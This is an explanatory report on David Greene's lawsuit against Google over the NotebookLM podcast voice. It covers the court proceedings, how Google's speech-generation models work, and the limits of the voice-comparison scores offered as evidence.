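# David Greene's lawsuit against Google over the NotebookLM podcast voice

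## The dispute and the people in it

David Greene is an American radio journalist who spent years as a host of "Morning Edition", a news programme on the public network NPR. In January 2026 he sued Google over a synthetic voice in Audio Overviews, a feature of its research tool NotebookLM that turns a user's documents into a podcast-style talk between two artificial hosts, one male and one female. Greene (2026) alleges in the *Complaint* that Google made the male host's voice by copying his own. Google spokesperson José Castañeda called the allegations "baseless" and told the Washington Post that the sound of the voice "is based on a paid professional actor Google hired". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice*, a reprint of the Post's story, is the fullest account of how the dispute began.

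Google could lose even if its account of the actor is true, because California law can hold a company liable for hiring an imitator. The actor may sound like Greene by accident or because somebody at Google wanted that sound. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, told the Post that Greene does not necessarily have to show that Google trained NotebookLM on his voice. Castañeda's statement covers only the sound of one voice and leaves open what other speech the underlying model learned from. TheWrap paraphrased a Google spokesperson as saying that the company hired an actor "to train the tool", which is a somewhat different claim.

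Greene alleges that Google trained its voice model on recordings of his broadcasts. He also makes an alternative claim that could stand even if the first fails: "regardless of the precise technical means used", Google deliberately made the male host voice so similar to his that ordinary listeners took it for him.

### Greene and Google

Greene grew up in Pittsburgh, where he sat at Pirates baseball games pretending to be the announcer. In high school, he and two friends turned the morning announcements into a sort of radio show. He joined NPR in 2005, covered the White House for four years, and followed Hillary Clinton's entire 2008 presidential campaign. The White House Correspondents' Association gave him its Merriman Smith Award that year for deadline reporting. He was later NPR's Moscow correspondent, and wrote "Midnight in Siberia", a bestseller about a journey on the Trans-Siberian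 Railway.

He became a host of "Morning Edition" in 2012 and also hosted "Up First", NPR's morning news podcast. The Post, citing NPR, reports that he hosted "Morning Edition" from 2012 to 2020 for an audience of about 13 million; Greene says he left in 2021. He then co-founded a company, Fearless Media, and took over "Left, Right & Center", a political podcast from the Southern California station KCRW, on which he takes the moderate's role between pundits from the left and the right. He also has two newer shows, one of them an interview podcast about sport.

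Greene's career matters to the case because he has to persuade a court that people know his voice. Grimmelmann said it was an open question whether the voice is famous enough for ordinary listeners to recognise it in NotebookLM. His career also shaped that voice. Don Gonyea, NPR's longtime political correspondent, taught Greene to sound conversational by imagining a friend in the room instead of a mass audience. Many other broadcasters aim for the same style, and the hosts of Audio Overviews are meant to sound conversational too.

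The defendants are Google LLC and its parent company, Alphabet Inc. Both are headquartered in Mountain View, in Santa Clara County, so Greene, who lives in California, could sue in that county's Superior Court.

### What a NotebookLM user does and hears

Google released the first version of NotebookLM in July 2023 and added Audio Overviews, the feature that introduced the disputed voice, in September 2024. Summaries of the case sometimes conflate the two releases. For example, Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026), a law firm's digest, describes NotebookLM as an AI podcasting product released in July 2023.

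A user first adds material to a "notebook", a folder that holds up to fifty items, such as PDFs, web pages, text files or links to YouTube videos. One click then generates what Google calls a "deep dive", a conversation in which the two hosts summarise the material, draw connections between its topics and banter, with the "uhms" and false starts of unscripted talk. The user can download the recording. Since October 2024 users have also been able to give the hosts instructions before they begin. The default voices are the same whatever the notebook contains. According to Greene, the male voice, which his lawyers call "Charlie", was still the default when he filed suit.

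In October 2024 a writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school and research centre, tested NotebookLM by uploading background reading and audio interviews recorded in Spanish with children and their parents. Within minutes it produced a conversation in English between two hosts. The writer found the hosts' observations banal and could not place the female voice, but thought the male one "sounded eerily like" Greene. This was more than a year before the lawsuit, so the case could not have prompted the comparison.

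In December 2024, Spotify brought the same two hosts to a much wider audience. It used NotebookLM to give listeners a personalised podcast about their listening habits as part of "Spotify Wrapped", its yearly summary of what each customer has played. Spotify offered the podcast in English in seven countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Greene counts the partnership among the commercial uses of his voice. He also cites Spotify's record engagement that season, but those figures cover the whole Wrapped campaign and don't measure what the podcast, let alone one voice in it, contributed. Google has not disclosed how many people use NotebookLM.

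### How Greene learned of the voice

Greene had not heard of NotebookLM until a former colleague emailed him in autumn 2024. "I'm probably the 148th person to ask this," the colleague wrote, before asking whether he had licensed his voice to Google. Greene looked the tool up and, as he told the Post, was "completely freaked out". He recognised the cadence, the intonation, and the "uhhs" and "likes" that he had worked for years to cut down but never quite got rid of. He played it to his wife, and her eyes popped. More messages came from friends, relatives and co-workers, and he says he also heard from journalists and from people who had tried the Spotify podcast. He then consulted a company that uses software to compare voices, and its results form part of his case. He alleges that Google never asked for his permission.

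The Post found users online who said the voice sounded like Greene's, but others thought of Leo Laporte, a former technology podcaster, or of "Armchair Expert", the comedy podcast that Dax Shepard and Monica Padman host. These guesses are weak evidence either way, since nobody knows how many listeners had no one in mind, but they make it harder to argue that the resemblance is obvious to everybody.

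Greene's objection is partly about money. Companies pay to license well-known people's voices, and he argues that a public association with NotebookLM makes his less attractive to potential licensees. Speaking to the Post, he stressed a more personal objection, saying, "My voice is, like, the most important part of who I am." He had read in the Guardian that people could use the tool to spread conspiracy theories, and he was troubled that a voice like his might lend them credibility. This worry bears on his current job as a presenter, which is to keep political opponents talking to each other, because any user can make the male host voice say things he never would. He thinks Google should have asked him, but he told the Post that he is not an anti-AI activist and is not lobbying for new laws.

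### The four claims

A complaint is the document that starts a civil lawsuit. In it the plaintiff sets out what he believes happened, which legal rules the defendant broke and what he wants the court to order. Its contents are allegations, and the plaintiff has to prove them later if the defendant disputes them. Greene asks for a jury trial and brings four claims, all under California law:

- Under section 3344 of the state's Civil Code, he claims that Google knowingly used his voice, without his consent, in NotebookLM and in its advertising.
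- Under the common-law right of publicity, a parallel rule that judges developed through their decisions, he claims that Google took a core part of his identity, his voice, for its own commercial advantage.
- Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, he claims that Google misled the public by promoting its AI hosts without disclosing that it had engineered one of them to imitate him.
- Under the doctrine of unjust enrichment, he claims that Google profited from the value of his voice and should in fairness hand those profits over.

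The first two claims rest on the right of publicity, which is a person's right under state law to control the commercial use of their identity, including their name, likeness and voice. Much of the litigation so far has depended on the difference between this right and copyright, which is federal law and protects particular works, such as a recorded podcast episode. If someone sells copies of an episode of "Left, Right & Center", whoever owns the recording, perhaps a station or a production company, can sue for copyright infringement. If someone hires a mimic to read an advertisement in Greene's voice, nobody has copied a recording, so the owner of the recordings has no copyright claim, but Greene may have a claim under the right of publicity.

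Greene does not separate the two very carefully. He uses the language of a copyright case when he writes of "stolen copies" of his voice and asks the court to declare that "such infringement is willful", and Google made use of this.

### The course of the case

Greene filed the lawsuit on 23 January 2026, according to the court clerk's stamp on the complaint. Many people first heard of it more than three weeks later, in the middle of February, when the Post published its story and other outlets followed. Both the Post and TheWrap correctly wrote that he had sued "last month".

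| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Google launches Audio Overviews |
| 23 January 2026 | Greene files his complaint in Santa Clara County Superior Court |
| 2 February 2026 | Greene serves the complaint on Google and Alphabet |
| 15 February 2026 | The Washington Post's story appears, and wider press coverage begins |
| 2 March 2026 | Google removes the case to federal court |
| 23 July 2026 | A federal judge remands it to the state court |
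| October 2026 | A state judge overrules Google's demurrer |

After being served with a complaint, meaning formally given it, a defendant has thirty days to remove the case, or transfer it from state court to federal court. Google did so on the twenty-eighth day. A defendant can remove a case only if it could originally have been filed in federal court, and Greene had pleaded only state-law claims. In its notice of removal, Google (2026) therefore argued that all four were in substance copyright claims because they concerned the copying and use of recordings. If so, the federal Copyright Act would displace them, which lawyers call preemption.

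The case went to Judge Charles Breyer in San Francisco, and the two sides argued for several months over what he should decide first. Breyer gave Google more time to respond to the complaint, according to *Judge Breyer grants Google's request for extension to answer* (2026) on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI litigation. Google then moved to dismiss the case. Greene asked Breyer to send the case back to state court (a remand) and to put Google's motion on hold until he had ruled on that request. In May, Breyer refused to put the motion on hold, the blog reported in *Judge Breyer agrees with Google and denies stay of its motion* (2026).

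Breyer still granted Greene's motion to remand. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), he held that the claims concern a voice, which copyright does not cover. Greene's lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner say in *BSF Team Secures Early Victory for David Greene in AI Voice Lawsuit* that the order is believed to be among the first of its kind in AI. Greene won on the copyright question and the choice of court. But Google had also argued that, copyright aside, he had no valid claim, and Breyer did not reach that argument once he had decided to send the case back. Six months to the day after Greene filed, no judge had ruled on whether his allegations, if true, would amount to a violation of California law.

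Google put that question to the state court with a demurrer, an objection that a complaint states no valid claim even if every fact alleged in it is true. The complaint may lack a required element or enough detail. In an unrelated case before the Santa Clara County Superior Court in April 2026, General Motors demurred to a claim of fraudulent concealment, arguing in part that the plaintiff had not described the fraud specifically enough. If the judge "sustains" the demurrer, the plaintiff often gets a chance to amend the complaint, and if the judge "overrules" it, the claims go forward.

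The judge overruled Google's demurrer, and Google must now answer Greene's allegations, according to *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026), in the trade publication Radio Ink on 29 October. A judge ruling on a demurrer has to assume that the plaintiff's alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not address the disagreement between Greene and Google over where the male host voice came from.

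## How NotebookLM's podcast voices are made

Google has published much about how its speech models work but very little about whose voices went into them. Two sources from October 2024, the month after Audio Overviews launched, come closest to describing the feature itself. *Pushing the frontiers of audio generation* (Borsos, Sharifi and Tagliasacchi, 2024), published on the website of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, outlines the speech technology. A few days earlier, NotebookLM product manager Raiza Martin and engineer Usama Bin Shafqat had discussed building the feature in a Latent Space podcast interview, *How NotebookLM Was Made*.

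Audio Overviews uses a language model to turn the user's documents into a script for two speakers, then a speech model to turn the script into sound. Shafqat said the team used Gemini 1.5, a Google language model that handled very long documents well, and worked closely with DeepMind's audio researchers. Greene's case concerns the speech model, although the script also affects the "uhms".

### Compressing speech into tokens

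A digital recording is a long list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Speech of decent quality takes 24,000 of them per second, which is far too many for a language model to handle over a whole conversation. Google's researchers therefore compress the sound first, with a codec, a program that shrinks audio and rebuilds it, much as MP3 software does. Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues (2021), in *SoundStream*, built theirs from three parts:

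- An encoder summarises every 320 numbers of the recording as one shorter list, which gives 75 summaries per second.
- A quantizer replaces each summary with the closest entries in a set of fixed tables, so that the codec only has to store the entries' numbers. These numbers are the tokens.
- A decoder looks the entries up again and turns them back into a sound wave.

The quantizer needs several tables because a single one would be impossibly large. At 6,000 bits per second, each of the 75 summaries gets 80 bits, and a single table that used all 80 would need 2^80 entries, more than a trillion trillion. SoundStream can instead use eight tables of 1,024 entries, each using 10 bits. The first table supplies a rough match for the summary, each later table supplies the closest match for the error that remains, and the decoder works from the sum of all eight matches. Zeghidour and colleagues trained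 the three parts together, alongside other networks that learned to tell rebuilt audio from the original, which pushed the decoder towards natural sound.

*WaveRVQ* (2026), which proposes a variant of this type of codec, reports that such codecs are still widely used in speech synthesis. SoundStream compresses music and background noise as well as speech. Who speaks depends on which tokens the next model produces, not on SoundStream.

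### Predicting the tokens

In *AudioLM*, Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022) describe a model of the same name that treats the tokens the way a language model treats words. It estimates which token is likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. They trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech, without transcripts. With SoundStream's tokens alone, the voice stayed constant but the speech was often close to babble. So they added "semantic" tokens, which another network computes from the recording and which mostly capture what someone is saying. AudioLM predicts these first, then the coarse SoundStream tokens, which carry the speaker's identity and the room's acoustics, and finally the tokens for fine detail.

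One experiment with AudioLM bears directly on Greene's case. Researchers trained a classifier to recognise 291 speakers, then had AudioLM generate sound from the semantic tokens of real recordings. AudioLM kept the words but changed the speakers, and the classifier picked the original speaker only 3.2% of the time (chance would give 0.3%). When the researchers gave AudioLM three seconds of a recording, including the sound, and had it continue the speech, the classifier recognised the speaker 92.6% of the time. None of these speakers had been in AudioLM's training data. Human listeners asked whether a continuation was real or synthetic were right 51.2% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

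Rhythm and intonation varied only slightly when AudioLM changed the speaker, so Borsos and colleagues concluded that the semantic tokens encode most of both. Greene says he recognised his cadence as well as his sound, and in a system like AudioLM the two can come from different people. A host's sound could come from a hired actor, as Google says it does, and some of the delivery could come from other speech in the training data. Whether Audio Overviews works that way is unknown.

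The next model, SoundStorm, could produce conversations. In *SoundStorm*, Borsos, Sharifi and colleagues (2023) made generation about a hundred times faster by predicting many tokens at once. They trained a version on roughly 100,000 hours of dialogue with automatic transcripts that marked each change of speaker. To make a new conversation, they supplied a script with the same markers and a voice prompt, a short recording for the model to continue. The model produced up to thirty seconds of natural dialogue in the voices of the people in the prompts, some of them volunteer voice actors, even though the training data didn't include those people.

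Latent Space reported that many people suspected SoundStorm was behind Audio Overviews, but that Martin and Shafqat did not confirm it. Five days later, DeepMind wrote that its latest speech technology builds on earlier research, namely SoundStream, AudioLM and SoundStorm.

### What Google has disclosed about the training

The 2024 model takes a script with speaker markers and generates two minutes of dialogue in under three seconds on a single chip. It can do this because its codec uses fewer tokens, just over 5,000 for two minutes of speech. AudioLM's version of SoundStream produced 600 per second, or 72,000 for two minutes.

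DeepMind first pretrained the model on "hundreds of thousands of hours of speech data" to give it general ability. The researchers then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset of unscripted conversations between "a number of voice actors". These recordings had high sound quality, exact labels for who was speaking, and the "umm"s and "aah"s of real talk. According to Borsos and colleagues, fine-tuning made the model switch reliably between speakers and produce only studio-quality sound with realistic pauses, tone and timing.

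This fits Google's statement about a paid actor but doesn't confirm it. DeepMind's account leaves out where the pretraining speech came from, who the actors were, and whether either host's voice belongs to one of them. Its acknowledgments name six colleagues who worked on the dialogue data and may well know these details.

Google also hasn't explained how the model produces the same two voices every time. Without a prompt, AudioLM produced a different speaker from one sample to the next. Engineers could keep the hosts' voices constant by fine-tuning the model on two speakers until it reliably reproduced them, or by placing the same hidden voice prompt before every script, as in SoundStorm. On its help page *Generate Audio Overview in NotebookLM*, Google warns people who join the hosts' conversation that they may hear "random speaker switches, third voice, or voice glitches". Shafqat recalled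 that in early tests the French speech sometimes shifted between Canadian, French and American accents. Both problems are consistent with a model that can produce many voices and has to be restricted to two.

The sources disagree about where the hosts' "uhms" come from. Latent Space's written introduction to the interview attributes the interjections and pauses to the audio model and says they are not in the script. Shafqat's own answer was "a bit of both": the audio model imitates breathing, pauses and laughter, but the script has to signal where they would make sense. His answer is the better evidence because he built that part of the product, and it is consistent with SoundStorm, which produced hesitations where the transcript contained filler words. Google deliberately collected actors' speech with hesitations in it, so any host trained on that speech would say "uhh". This weakens one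 of Greene's reasons for recognising himself. A close match in how the host says "uhh", or in where the hesitations fall, would be stronger evidence.

The system running when Greene sued may not be the 2024 system that DeepMind described. When Google extended Audio Overviews to about 75 languages in 2025, it was also moving to audio production based entirely on Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google expands "Audio Overviews" to 75 languages using Gemini-based audio production*. Google's *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* advertises a model that can generate two-person, "NotebookLM-style" conversations from text. If the male host voice was still the default when Greene sued, as he alleges, Google's engineers presumably had to give the new system examples of that voice. They could have used the actor's recordings or the old model's output, and whichever they used would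 be worth examining.

### Four meanings of "trained on his voice"

The phrase "trained on his voice" could describe several different events, and a listener can't tell from a resemblance which of them occurred. An actor could also account for the resemblance without any training on Greene. The table compares four possibilities with Google's statement that the voice is "based on" a paid actor.

| What happened | Does it fit Google's statement? | Records that would show it |
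|---|---|---|
| Google used Greene's recordings to shape the male host voice, in fine-tuning or as a voice prompt | No, unless "based on" leaves room for a mixture | Lists of fine-tuning files; any voice prompts |
| Greene's recordings were in the pretraining data and nowhere else | Yes | Lists of pretraining files; download logs; licences |
| Google chose an actor because he sounded like Greene, or directed him to | Yes | Casting brief; audition notes; emails; session recordings |
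| Google hired an actor who happens to sound like Greene | Yes | The same casting papers, without any sign of Greene; the actor's earlier work |

Only the use of Greene's recordings to shape the host voice would conflict with what Google has said. Even so, Google's wording does not fully rule this out, because engineers could fine-tune a model on both the actor and other people.

Greene's voice may well be in the pretraining data, since DeepMind used so much speech and many of his broadcasts are online. But his share would probably be tiny. If, for example, the data held 300,000 hours of speech and 1,000 of them were Greene's, he would make up a third of one percent. With so many other voices in the data, there would be no obvious reason for the model to produce his for a host. The claim that Google trained the model on his voice would then be literally true, but it would explain very little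 about why the host sounds like him.

Castañeda's statement does least to address the possibility that Google picked or coached an actor to resemble Greene. The Latent Space interview suggests that there are documents to look for. Martin said the team had a "really good" character designer and had to be opinionated about "who are those two people talking". She was speaking of the hosts' personalities, and designing a personality is very different from imitating a particular broadcaster. Still, somebody at Google thought carefully about what the hosts should be like, and may have written it down. The team also held many listening sessions before it brought in outside raters, and anyone who noticed a resemblance to Greene might have mentioned it then.

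The actor's raw session recordings would probably be the most useful evidence. If he sounds like Greene in them, the resemblance came from the actor, and the casting papers should help show whether anyone wanted it. If only the finished host sounds like Greene, something changed the voice after recording, and the lists of training files and voice prompts become much more important.

More than one explanation could be true. Google might have had years of "Morning Edition" in its pretraining data and also hired an actor whose voice happened to resemble Greene's. Finding Greene's name in a list of training files would prove part of his allegation, but it wouldn't show why the host sounds the way it does.

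### Testing the complaint's technical claims

Google holds nearly all of these records, so Greene had to rely on indirect evidence. The complaint gives three reasons to conclude that his speech was used to train AudioLM: he is well known, the output closely matches his voice, and Google had the technical means to capture radio, podcasts and audiobooks. These reasons make it plausible that Google had his recordings but fall well short of showing that it used them. The Post's story in The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the suit offers no proof that it did. The voice-comparison results, which Greene pleads separately, measure only how similar the two voices are.

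The complaint claims that Greene's voice "cannot and would not" appear in the podcasts unless it had been in the training data. This is wrong about Google's technology. In 2022, AudioLM could continue the voice of a speaker absent from its training data after hearing three seconds of sound, and in 2023 SoundStorm did the same for two people in conversation. Google could also have fine-tuned its model on an actor who sounds like Greene, which would produce a similar voice.

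This doesn't clear Google. If its engineers had used a clip of Greene as a voice prompt, they would have taken his voice from his recordings without training on them in the usual sense. He would have much the same grievance, and his alternative claim, which covers imitation by any technical means, would still apply. Judge Breyer's remand order also treats the case as one about the output of Google's AI rather than its input. The error matters mainly because it means Greene can't conclude from the resemblance alone that Google trained on his recordings.

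The complaint also alleges that Google "relied on its AudioLM technology to identify a voice" that could serve as the default host, and that Greene's was selected from the available options. Its statement that NotebookLM's technology derives from AudioLM agrees with DeepMind's account. But AudioLM generates sound. Borsos and colleagues describe how it continues a recording or produces speech in a new voice, and their method has no step that compares candidate hosts and chooses one. The allegation could reasonably mean that people at Google generated samples in many voices and picked the one they liked, but the complaint cites nothing to show that they did, or that a voice labelled as Greene's was among the options.

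The complaint also alleges that NotebookLM's users consistently choose Greene's voice. In the first version of Audio Overviews, users couldn't choose a voice because every podcast had the same two hosts. The popularity of the podcasts is therefore poor evidence that users preferred this voice to another.

The complaint is mistaken about the name. It describes ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, as "one of the creators behind NotebookLM" and says that ElevenLabs refers to the male host as "Charlie". Its source is the Latent Space interview, whose introduction mentions "our ElevenLabs-powered AI co-host Charlie". Charlie is Latent Space's own AI co-host, which had appeared in earlier episodes of that podcast and has nothing to do with Google. Martin and Shafqat credited DeepMind with building the speech side of NotebookLM.

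According to the interview, the team decided against naming the two hosts at the suggestion of Steven Johnson, an author who works on NotebookLM. Martin was amused that users kept trying to find out what the hosts were called. Loeb & Loeb nevertheless repeat "Charlie" in their summary of the case as though it were the voice's name.

The complaint accuses Google of inventing a fake character with an alias to hide its imitation of Greene, which it calls "even more insidious" than passing the host off as him. The mix-up undercuts that accusation because the alias belonged to someone else's podcast. It has no bearing on whether the male host voice sounds like Greene.

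## What the voice-comparison software measured

Greene's main technical evidence is a set of scores from a firm that compared the male host voice with his own. The scores are reasonable evidence that the host voice is closer to Greene's than to those of four other men at NPR, at least as software measures closeness. The firm's chief executive also concluded that Google had trained its model on Greene's voice, but this kind of software can't show that.

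### From a recording to a score

People use speaker-recognition software to decide whether the same person is talking in two recordings. It measures how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. A neural network then condenses the measurements into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents who is talking. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, trained dozens of these networks on recordings of 5,994 people, labeled by speaker. Most of the networks produced 192 numbers for each recording. Training pulls the embeddings of one person together and pushes those of different people apart, so nobody decides what each number should stand for.

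To compare two recordings, the software calculates the cosine similarity of their embeddings, a and b:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a is √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²), and the length of b is calculated the same way. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the score is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the score is 0 because they are at right angles. The lowest possible score is −1, for embeddings that point in opposite directions.

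A single recording may not represent a speaker's usual voice, so it helps to use several. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) averaged the embeddings of a person's genuine recordings and compared each new clip with that average. It used TitaNet, one of the models that Greene's firm used.

Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. Lowering the threshold increases false matches, in which the software takes two people for one, but reduces false rejections, in which it takes two recordings of one person for different people. To compare models, researchers often quote the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of mistake are equally common. The networks that Chen and colleagues trained had equal error rates between 1.09% and 5.59% on a standard benchmark. At that threshold, the most accurate network mistook about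 one in 92 pairs of different speakers for the same person.

A threshold for one model can't be applied to another. *MUTE* (2026), which describes a method for protecting recordings against voice cloning, used a model from the SpeechBrain toolkit and counted any score above 0.25 as the same speaker. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) used a model called ERes2NetV2 and treated scores above 0.70 as the sign of a convincing clone. A score of 0.60 would be well above the threshold in the first paper but too low to count as a convincing clone in the second.

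### The scores in Exhibit 2

Greene doesn't name the firm in his complaint, but describes it as an independent forensic software company that scans the internet for deepfakes and impersonations. He also repeats its claim of a 95% takedown rate within 17 hours. TheWrap's *Inside the AI Ground War Against Celebrity Deepfakes* gives the same two figures for a company called Loti. Loti is therefore a likely candidate, but this is an inference. Because the firm sells protection against impersonators, it has some commercial interest in finding them, which is a reason to repeat its test but not to dismiss it.

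The firm reported its results in an email to Greene and two people at the talent agency WME, and his lawyers attached the email to the complaint as Exhibit 2. The exhibit is a scan whose machine-readable text is scrambled in places. In that text, the date is 29 October 2021, nearly three years before Audio Overviews existed. The year is almost certainly 2024, because Greene first heard the voice that year and the firm also tested another recording titled "Election 2024".

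| Voices compared | Scores |
|---|---|
| Greene and the male host voice | 0.6101 (WeSpeaker ResNet-34), 0.6000 (TitaNet-Large), 0.5575 (model name unclear), 0.5300 (SpeechBrain) |
| A Martínez and the male host voice | 0.3500, 0.2785 |
| Gene Demby and the male host voice | 0.1369, about 0.09, 0.0807 |
| Adrian Ma and the male host voice | 0.1554, 0.1496 (either may be negative) |
| Darian Woods and the male host voice | 0.1096, 0.0627 (either may be negative) |
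| B.A. Parker and Ayesha Rascoe, apparently with the female host | 0.2125 (may be negative), 0.1110, 0.0776, −0.0370, −0.0402 |
| A Martínez and Greene | 0.3400, 0.2400 |

The scores for Greene and Martínez are clear. Some of the small scores follow a mark that could be a dash or a minus sign, and the scrambled layout makes it uncertain which of the two women some scores belong to. Neither problem affects the main result, that all four of Greene's scores are well above everyone else's.

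The gap between Greene's scores and the other hosts' is hard to measure exactly, because the email lists one score for each of the other hosts' recordings without the name of the model that produced it. Martínez's 0.35 is 0.18 below Greene's score if it came from SpeechBrain and 0.26 below if it came from WeSpeaker.

The complaint and the exhibit also seem to give different thresholds for the firm's test. According to the complaint, the firm regards any score above 50% as "relatively high" evidence of the same speaker, but the exhibit's text reads 30%. A scanner can easily turn a 5 into a 3, and Greene's lawyers presumably had the original email, so 50% may well be right. With a threshold of 30%, Martínez would match the male host voice in one of his two recordings. He would also match Greene, at 0.34, so the firm's own small test would contain a false match between two real people. With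 a threshold of 50% there is no false match, but Greene's SpeechBrain score only just passes.

The 0.25 threshold from *MUTE* doesn't help. Greene's score of 0.53 is well above it, but if SpeechBrain also scored the other hosts, both of Martínez's recordings would match the male host voice, and one would also match Greene.

The firm said it had tested other NPR hosts to make sure that the AI voice was not tuned to NPR voices in general. This was a sensible precaution because embeddings also carry information about recording conditions, as *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on identifying speakers, notes. Greene and the male host voice both have the clean sound of a good studio, which alone might have raised their score. Other NPR hosts presumably record in similar studios, yet they scored much lower, so the studio sound probably doesn't explain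 Greene's result.

However, the complaint overstates these results when it describes "little to no similarity" between the male host and the other NPR presenters. That description is fair for Demby, Ma and Woods but not for Martínez, whose higher score was more than half of Greene's. The two women are listed under a heading for the female host, so their scores can't show how unusual Greene's resemblance to the male host is.

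That leaves four men, too few to estimate how often the software makes a false match. Even if it wrongly matched one man in ten, a test of four men would produce no false matches about two times in three. The firm also did not report a score for Leo Laporte or Dax Shepard, although some listeners thought the AI hosts sounded like Laporte or like Shepard's podcast, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

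### Why "53–60%" is not a chance

The firm multiplied its scores by 100 and wrote that they indicate "a confidence of 53-60%" that Google used Greene's voice to train the model. (The highest score, 0.6101, rounds to 61%.) In the same email, the firm explained that the range runs from −100% to 100%. The percentages are cosine similarities, not probabilities, which can't be negative.

Mistaking the score for a probability could mislead a court in either direction. In most civil cases the plaintiff has to show that his account is more likely than not, and someone who misread "53%" this way might think Greene had barely done so. But 0.53 could be much stronger evidence than "53%" suggests if the model rarely scores two different people that high. The score can't be interpreted without knowing how the model behaves.

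Press coverage repeated the confusion. The Inquirer's article reports a "confidence rating of 53% to 60%" that Greene's voice was used in training, and says a score above zero means the voices are similar. By that standard, the male host's voice is similar to Gene Demby's, which scored above zero in all three recordings.

Scores for deliberate clones give only a rough sense of scale. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025), a paper on a voice-cloning system, reports average similarities between 0.69 and 0.80 for the voices the system cloned. Greene's scores are lower, but they came from a different recognition model, so the difference is not evidence that Google didn't copy him.

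Forensic examiners have a better way to express the strength of a match. They calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be under two competing explanations:

likelihood ratio = probability of this score if the speaker is the same ÷ probability of this score if the speakers are different

Suppose a score near 0.60 occurred in 20% of comparisons between recordings of the same man, but in only 0.1% of comparisons between different men. The likelihood ratio would be 20 ÷ 0.1, or 200, and the score would be strong evidence for the same speaker. If it occurred in 10% of comparisons between different men, the ratio would be 2, and the score would be very weak evidence. To find the real figures, the firm would have needed scores for many pairs of recordings like the ones at issue, with speakers it already knew, and the email doesn't include any.

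*Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) cites guidelines from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes that specify this approach. A likelihood ratio of 200 means that the evidence multiplies the previous odds that the speaker is the same by 200. It doesn't mean that those odds are now 200 to 1, because the result also depends on how many other people could have been the speaker.

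### How many other men would match?

A made-up example shows why that number matters. If 1,000 men other than the true source have voices broadly comparable to the male host's, and the software wrongly matches one in 200 of them, about five will match by chance. If the software always matches the true source, that makes about six matches, and a man we know only to be a match has roughly a one-in-six chance of being the source.

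The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. The true source is certain to match, and anyone else has a 1 in 200 chance of matching, so the ratio is 200. Before the test, the odds that a particular man was the source were 1 to 1,000. Multiplying by 200 makes them 1 to 5, which is a one in six chance.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With 10,000 comparable voices, there would be about fifty false matches, and the chance that a match is correct would fall to one in 51. With 1,000 voices and a false-match rate of one in 2,000, it would rise to about two in three. Nobody has published the real false-match rate for the firm's method or a count of the men who sound roughly like the male host.

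The firm's use of four models helps less than it seems, because their errors may not be independent. If they were, two different men would hardly ever match on all four. But all four models compared the same two voices, and they could all wrongly match a man to the host because the two voices really are close.

Yang and colleagues recount that in 1944 two researchers at Bell Laboratories wrote a classified report on identifying enemy radio operators from pictures of their speech. To account for chance resemblance, the researchers suggested collecting figures on how common each vocal feature was, because a similarity that many speakers share is less informative than a rare one. Lawrence Kersta, who made "voiceprints" famous in 1962, largely dropped this concern. He reported that people identified speakers correctly 99.65% of the time in closed-set experiments, in which the right speaker is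 always among the candidates. The firm compared the male host voice with Greene and four other men, but the source of that voice may not be among the five. If Google's account is true, the source is an actor whom the firm never tested.

Unlike the man in the example, Greene was not chosen at random. The firm tested him because people who knew his voice had already noticed a likeness. This makes him a better candidate than a man picked from a thousand, but it also makes the match less surprising, because a man who sounds like the host to listeners is more likely than other men to match it in the software, even if nobody copied him. If one in five such soundalikes would match without being copied, rather than one in 200, the likelihood ratio would fall from 200 to 5. Greene can use both what listeners noticed and what the software measured, but he can't treat them as independent evidence.

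Software and people don't judge voices in the same way, so it is uncertain how much their judgments overlap. Chen and colleagues compared their networks' scores with ratings from 13 listeners, who judged how alike two speakers sounded on a scale from 1 to 6. For the 16,905 pairs of different speakers, the rank correlation between scores and ratings ranged from about 0.08 to 0.50, depending on the network, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order. Networks that were better at recognising speakers didn't agree more closely with listeners. Across 35 training set-ups, the correlation between a network's error rate and its agreement with listeners was only 0.07.

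This finding helps Greene a little, because the fact that people picked him out by ear may inflate the software score less than one would expect. But it also means the firm's scores can't replace evidence about what ordinary listeners hear. If the source of the podcast voice is an actor, Greene and the actor are different speakers, and many of these networks match human judgments poorly on such pairs.

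### When one of the voices is synthetic

The useful question is whether the sound of the Audio Overview voice derives from Greene. It makes little sense to ask whether he is the "speaker", because nobody spoke the words, whereas in an ordinary criminal case somebody spoke the words in both recordings. According to the Inquirer's article, people mostly use comparison software to find or rule out an exact match between real human voices.

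Malinka and colleagues cloned the voices of four Czech public figures from about three minutes of speech each, using a 2024 service from ElevenLabs and an older system, YourTTS. A practising forensic examiner then compared the clones with genuine recordings of the same people, using software that turns embeddings into a likelihood ratio. Four other genuine recordings received ratios from 3.1 to 388, correctly favouring the same speaker. All four YourTTS clones scored below 1, which favours different speakers. The ElevenLabs clones scored 32.7, 14.9, 4.6 and 0.002.

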